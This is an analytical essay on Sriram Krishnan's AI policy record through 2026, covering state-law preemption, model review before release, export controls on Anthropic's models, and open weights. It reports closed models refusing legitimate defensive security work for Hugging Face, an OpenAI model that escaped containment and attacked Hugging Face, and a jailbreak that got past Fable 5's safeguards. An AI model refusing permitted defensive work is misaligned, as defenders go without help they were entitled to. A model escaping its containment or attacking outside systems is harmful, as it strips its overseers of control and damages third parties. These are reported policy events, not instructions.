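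Krishnan was still disparaging the AI safety movement's worries in early 2026. At India's AI summit, he urged the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism", according to Revolving Door Project.

### Fifty sets of rules

His complaint that safety groups were making national law through California is part of his broader case against state regulation. He said on Law, disrupted that a start-up with a new model should not have to hire lawyers to work out how to launch it in 50 states. He argued that in practice the biggest states, California and New York, decide the rules for everyone, because no company can realistically stay out of them. As a warning, he said he could not use Meta's Muse Spark model while traveling in Europe because Meta had found it too complicated to launch there.

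The European example shows that one set of strict rules can keep a product out, but it shows little about the burden of having fifty sets. And most state AI laws have little to do with the safety movement. John Quinn, whose firm surveys them, told Krishnan that the most common subjects were deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would oppose the vast majority of proposed state bills if asked. The company did back California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires leading AI companies to be more open about their work. But Mowshowitz noted that Sacks had praised the same bill as a candidate for a national standard only a week before he attacked Clark.

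Clark said he would prefer a federal standard too. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about what Congress should replace the state laws with, and whether it should override them before passing a replacement.

SB 1047, Krishnan's favorite example of a bad state law, never became law. Contrary to what he told Quinn, the version that the legislature passed in August 2024 did not ban open models or make chief executives criminally liable. Besides the safety plans and liability that Casado had described, it required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. It also let the state attorney general sue developers for civil penalties.

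The criminal part may have come from an earlier draft, which required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Senator Wiener took this out before the final votes, and even under that draft the offense would have been lying to the state, not publishing a model that someone else misused.

Krishnan has a stronger case on open models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it, so a cautious legal department might have advised against releasing a very capable one. This could have discouraged some releases of the largest models, but it would not have affected smaller ones or made open source illegal across the country.

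### The executive order and Congress

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but Congress removed the provision before the bill became law. Republicans tried again on 20 November with the annual defense bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). That attempt also failed. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that the moratorium's supporters had not found even 50 votes in the Senate and that future attempts would probably need 60.

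So the White House acted alone, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Krishnan helped draft the order and was in the Oval Office for the signing. He said afterwards that it would protect AI companies from "onerous state laws", Revolving Door Project reported. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and threats to funding.

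Krishnan also worked on the national framework that followed, a set of recommendations to Congress. He summarized the administration's aims as the "four Cs":

- creators, who should have protection against, for example, a song that imitates Taylor Swift
- communities, which should have rights when someone builds a data center nearby
- children, whom chatbots should not lead into harm
- censorship, by which he meant removing political and other bias from models

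He told *Law, disrupted* that the order protected people in these areas until Congress passed a law. That overstates the order, which lists them as goals for the future law and gives a singer or a child no new rights. According to Tree of Woe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, the framework's section on children would let states keep enforcing general child protection laws, including bans on sexual abuse material made with AI, but warns Congress against "open-ended liability". None of the four Cs covers weapons or loss of control, which safety groups most wanted a federal law to address.

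Some people on the safety side were willing to bargain. In October 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier models, before child safety and jobs drew attention away from their concerns. Hashim argued in Transformer that such a deal would betray the advocates' allies and still not pass. He preferred a narrower deal in which federal rules on frontier safety would replace only the state laws on that subject.

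In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a real offer in a draft bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, published in June, was broadly right about its reception. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because it included preemption of state laws, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht complained that the campaign did not mention what the bill would do for safety. Krishnan can cite this as evidence that his opponents were guarding their influence in the states. They could answer that they had no reason to trade laws already in force for promises from an administration that called them doomers.

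In July Krishnan told Quinn that there had been "a lot of progress" on the framework, with support from many on the right and some on the left, but that he did not know whether it would pass. By October Anthropic, which Sacks had blamed for the states' activity, was circulating its own bill in Congress that would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. In November the Democrats won both houses. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this made strong federal AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. As of early December 2026 Congress has not passed a law to replace the states' rules.

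## 2026: government review of new models and the case for open weights

Congress had written no rules for the most capable models, so in 2026 the administration quickly made its own, mostly in reaction to Anthropic. The company had built Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Krishnan told *Law, disrupted* that Anthropic went to the government on its own initiative, a week or two before it announced Project Glasswing, its program for letting defenders use the model first. Officials saw a chance to fix American software but worried about what a teenage hacker or a foreign state could do with the same tool before the fixes were in. Krishnan said the vice president trusted companies like Microsoft to look after themselves but kept asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana.

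Mythos met Krishnan's old challenge to show him something a model could do that a college student with Google could not.

On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities. CAISI had already done more than 40 evaluations. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits Krishnan with helping to broker the deals and says they gave the government 30 days with each model. The official notice credits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and mentions neither Krishnan nor a 30-day window. It also describes the agreements as renegotiated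 versions of older partnerships.

Some officials wanted much more oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting every new model. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said companies should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today*. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures. The narrower order he signed on 2 June asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

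The request is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be for the framework to apply, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

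### The June export controls

Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The administration's harshest intervention in AI came six days later, so he could not have been reacting to it.

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version, which had safeguards to block hacking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

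Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China or Russia could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that the company understood the cause to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. The company had good reason to play the problem down, but it also said that no testers had yet found a method that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release anything.

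Late in June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described this as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. He withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

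Krishnan was at the White House throughout, but the decision looks like Lutnick's. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export office, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described influence passing from Sacks and Krishnan to a wider group that included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Amazon had told about its concerns over Anthropic's safety. Somebody could still have asked Krishnan for his view, but he is clearly responsible for the defense he gave afterwards.

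### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

"There will not be an FDA for AI," Krishnan told the Financial Times on 3 July, adding that a central agency that required a team of lawyers before each release would never happen under Trump, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. Later that month, he argued to Quinn that the government can oppose red tape and still want to protect power plants and banks. He said it was asking only a handful of companies for advance notice, and only about models at the frontier of a few dangerous abilities, so that defenders of American systems could see them "maybe a few days" before attackers did.

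This description of the executive order is nearly right, though 30 days is more than a few days. Advance notice also makes sense, because a model that finds flaws helps whoever gets it first. Krishnan has been right about the FDA in the literal sense. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such agency for AI, and Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks, whereas drug approvals can take years.

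The June controls are much harder to fit into his account. Axios wrote that Lutnick was "effectively creating a licensing regime", and Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the action a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model. The controls came ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming licences. When Quinn asked whether the government might block a release, Krishnan called the question theoretical and moot, saying the companies and the government had the same goals and worked well together. The government had taken two models off the market the month before, over the developer's objections, and had also paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

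Krishnan's explanation, which he credited to Sacks, was that Anthropic had surprised the government. That may be true of Mythos in the spring. It is less convincing for Fable, because Anthropic said the US government had spent weeks before the launch helping to test Fable's safeguards.

The underlying problem is that Krishnan treats a formal process purely as a burden on companies, when it also limits officials.

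The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out in July that even a strict vetting system set up by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals, while the White House's process did little or none of either. Anthropic took a similar position, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure. Krishnan's best reply would be that the White House's process is faster, since an agency with hearings and appeals might well have kept Fable offline for longer than Lutnick did. But a slow procedure would still let companies plan, which they can't do when a letter arrives at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

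The controls also undercut his complaint that Biden had kept American technology from allies. For two weeks in June, Lutnick's order barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from Anthropic's best models. Krishnan did not mention this when he told Quinn how happy allies now were with American policy.

His other example of bad regulation was nuclear power. He said that for more than thirty years before this administration, "not a single reactor was approved." That is wrong, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and both were producing power by 2024. It also licensed several others that utilities never built. But the commission had approved no new reactor construction for more than thirty years before Vogtle. That gap fairly illustrates how a licensing system can coincide with an industry's stagnation,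 although high costs and the accident at Three Mile Island also contributed a lot to the stagnation.

### International bodies and the Hassabis proposal

Quinn asked about international regulation, which China's president, Xi Jinping, had been promoting. Krishnan was suspicious of the idea. He said America leads in chips, models and data centers, and it would be foolish to hand that lead to "a bunch of bureaucrats" far away who do not have America's interests at heart. He expected such regulation to produce something like a worldwide version of Europe's cookie banners.

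Krishnan spoke favorably, though, of a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Quinn had understood it as a US-led global watchdog that would review new models for 30 days, but Krishnan told him this was a misreading and that Hassabis wanted a self-regulatory organization, through which an industry sets and enforces its own rules. Krishnan compared it to the Motion Picture Association of America, whose film ratings kept the government from judging films itself. He argued that AI companies have the talent and computing power to test models for hacking or biological dangers, so they should do it together and let the public hold them accountable. He also wanted British and European model companies to be involved.

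So he objects less to foreigners having a say than to foreign governments having control. That position is coherent, but the film comparison is poor. Ratings help people decide what to watch, and a badly rated film mostly affects those who see it, but a misused model can take down the systems of a hospital that never used it. The member companies also share an interest in not slowing each other down, so a body of this kind would need someone outside it with the power to step in. Krishnan's fear of losing control also seems overdone, at least for testing. The British government's AI Security Institute was among those that tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and that gave Britain no power over whether Anthropic released it.

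### The case for open weights

Krishnan has favored open-weight models for as long as he has talked about AI policy, but his reasons have changed. In 2023 he wanted to stop two or three companies from controlling AI, and by 2026 he was talking mostly about customers and China.

He told Quinn that many companies want a frontier model for their hardest problems and something else for the rest. An open-weight model lets them keep control, retrain the model and avoid paying a frontier developer's profit margin on every token. He also sees a security benefit, because users can examine the model and adapt it. The arguments about control, retraining and price are solid, and businesses act on them. The security argument needs qualifying because, although researchers with a model's parameters can run experiments that they could not run on a closed model, nobody can read billions of numbers and tell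 what the model will do.

The AI Action Plan had made much the same case in 2025. It described open models as useful to start-ups that don't want to depend on one supplier, and to businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also described them as strategically valuable because they could become the standard in some industries and in research around the world. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and recommended helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

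A year later, Krishnan admitted that the results were disappointing. He named Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and a model from the start-up Thinking Machines, and judged the American models "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead". He listed Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Quinn had brought up, among several very good Chinese models, and said their quality is why America's overall lead is small. In September, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, named four Chinese models among the most capable open models: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

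Hedlin notes that some developers of open models also struggle to raise capital, because investors see less profit in something that anyone can download for free. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who produce open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This would involve the government much more than letting Silicon Valley "cook". If Krishnan is right that America must win on open weights, keeping government out of the way, as he prefers, may not be enough.

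The strategy also lets Chinese developers download American open models. This does little harm while the American models are no better than the Chinese ones, but Krishnan wants them to be better, and the further ahead they are, the more the United States gives away. That may be worth it if the goal is market share, which is Krishnan's measure, but it is much more doubtful by Mowshowitz's measure, which is who can use the technology.

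### The Hugging Face incident

Krishnan's favorite recent evidence for open weights was an OpenAI model that escaped its network in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. In his telling, Hugging Face asked the leading closed models to help with its defense, and they refused because the work looked like hacking. A Chinese open-weight model then did the job well. He called this "a wonderful advertisement for open weight models", but said he would much rather an American one had done it.

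If that account is accurate, it exposes a fault in closed models. Attackers and defenders can make the same request, so a developer that is afraid of helping attackers will sometimes refuse defenders. Anthropic conceded in June that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. One solution is open weights, which defenders can use in an emergency without asking for permission. Another is for developers to give vetted defenders a version that refuses less. Developers already do this for CAISI's testers, and Project Glasswing was based on a similar idea.

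Krishnan also contrasted a closed model that attacked with an open one that helped. The contrast is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's model got out because containment failed, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had published its parameters. The open model was useful to Hugging Face because it would do what the closed ones would not, which would make it just as useful to an attacker.

### Releases that nobody can take back

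The main objection to open weights, as Hedlin acknowledges, is that nobody can recall them or keep their safeguards in place. Lutnick could force Fable offline within hours because it ran on a service Anthropic controlled. With an equally capable open-weight model, he could at most have stopped further downloads.

Hedlin reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. If that lag holds, hacking skills that only a closed model had in April will be available for anyone to download between August and November. Krishnan argued for early notice because defenders need time to repair their systems, and this estimate suggests roughly how much time they have. A few days' warning helps with the most urgent repairs, but a small water utility may take longer than seven months to replace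 its software. For open models, only a review before release can still change anything, so the voluntary system Krishnan defended is more important for open developers than for closed ones.

Hedlin accepts these risks but thinks banning open-weight models would be a mistake. He argues that under an American ban, China's models would still spread, without American competition and in some cases with weaker protections. He would rather the United States use its strength in safety research to build open models that lack dangerous abilities or have safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and share the methods with China. He adds that the two governments could more easily agree on common standards if both had frontier open models to regulate.

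Krishnan's argument against a ban is persuasive, at least while China keeps publishing open models. His hope for safer American models is less convincing. Someone who wants to attack a hospital will pick the most permissive model available, whichever country made it, so a safe American model protects people only if the dangerous alternatives disappear or their developers adopt the same methods. A safer model would also lose some of what he values, since one without hacking skills would have been less useful to Hugging Face that July.

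### After the White House

When he announced his departure, Krishnan said he would take a break and then work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI". The Next Web reported that he would keep advising the White House from outside and was starting an institution focused on AI policy. He was deliberately vague with Quinn, but said he thought the next 18 months to two years would be critical and that he wanted to help with areas such as data centers and bringing manufacturing back to the United States.

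Krishnan's plan for a venture fund became public in October. He was trying to raise about $500 million to invest in growth-stage and later-stage AI companies, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, adds that he would be the fund's only general partner and would favor American companies in national security and cybersecurity. He would look for businesses that could work closely with government, as aerospace companies do with NASA, and hoped to start investing by the end of the year. Possible backers included university endowments. The fund did not yet have a launch date.

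The fund fits what he argued in office. If he raises the money, he will profit when the government buys from the kinds of companies he used to say it should support, and anyone weighing his advice to the White House will have to take that into account.
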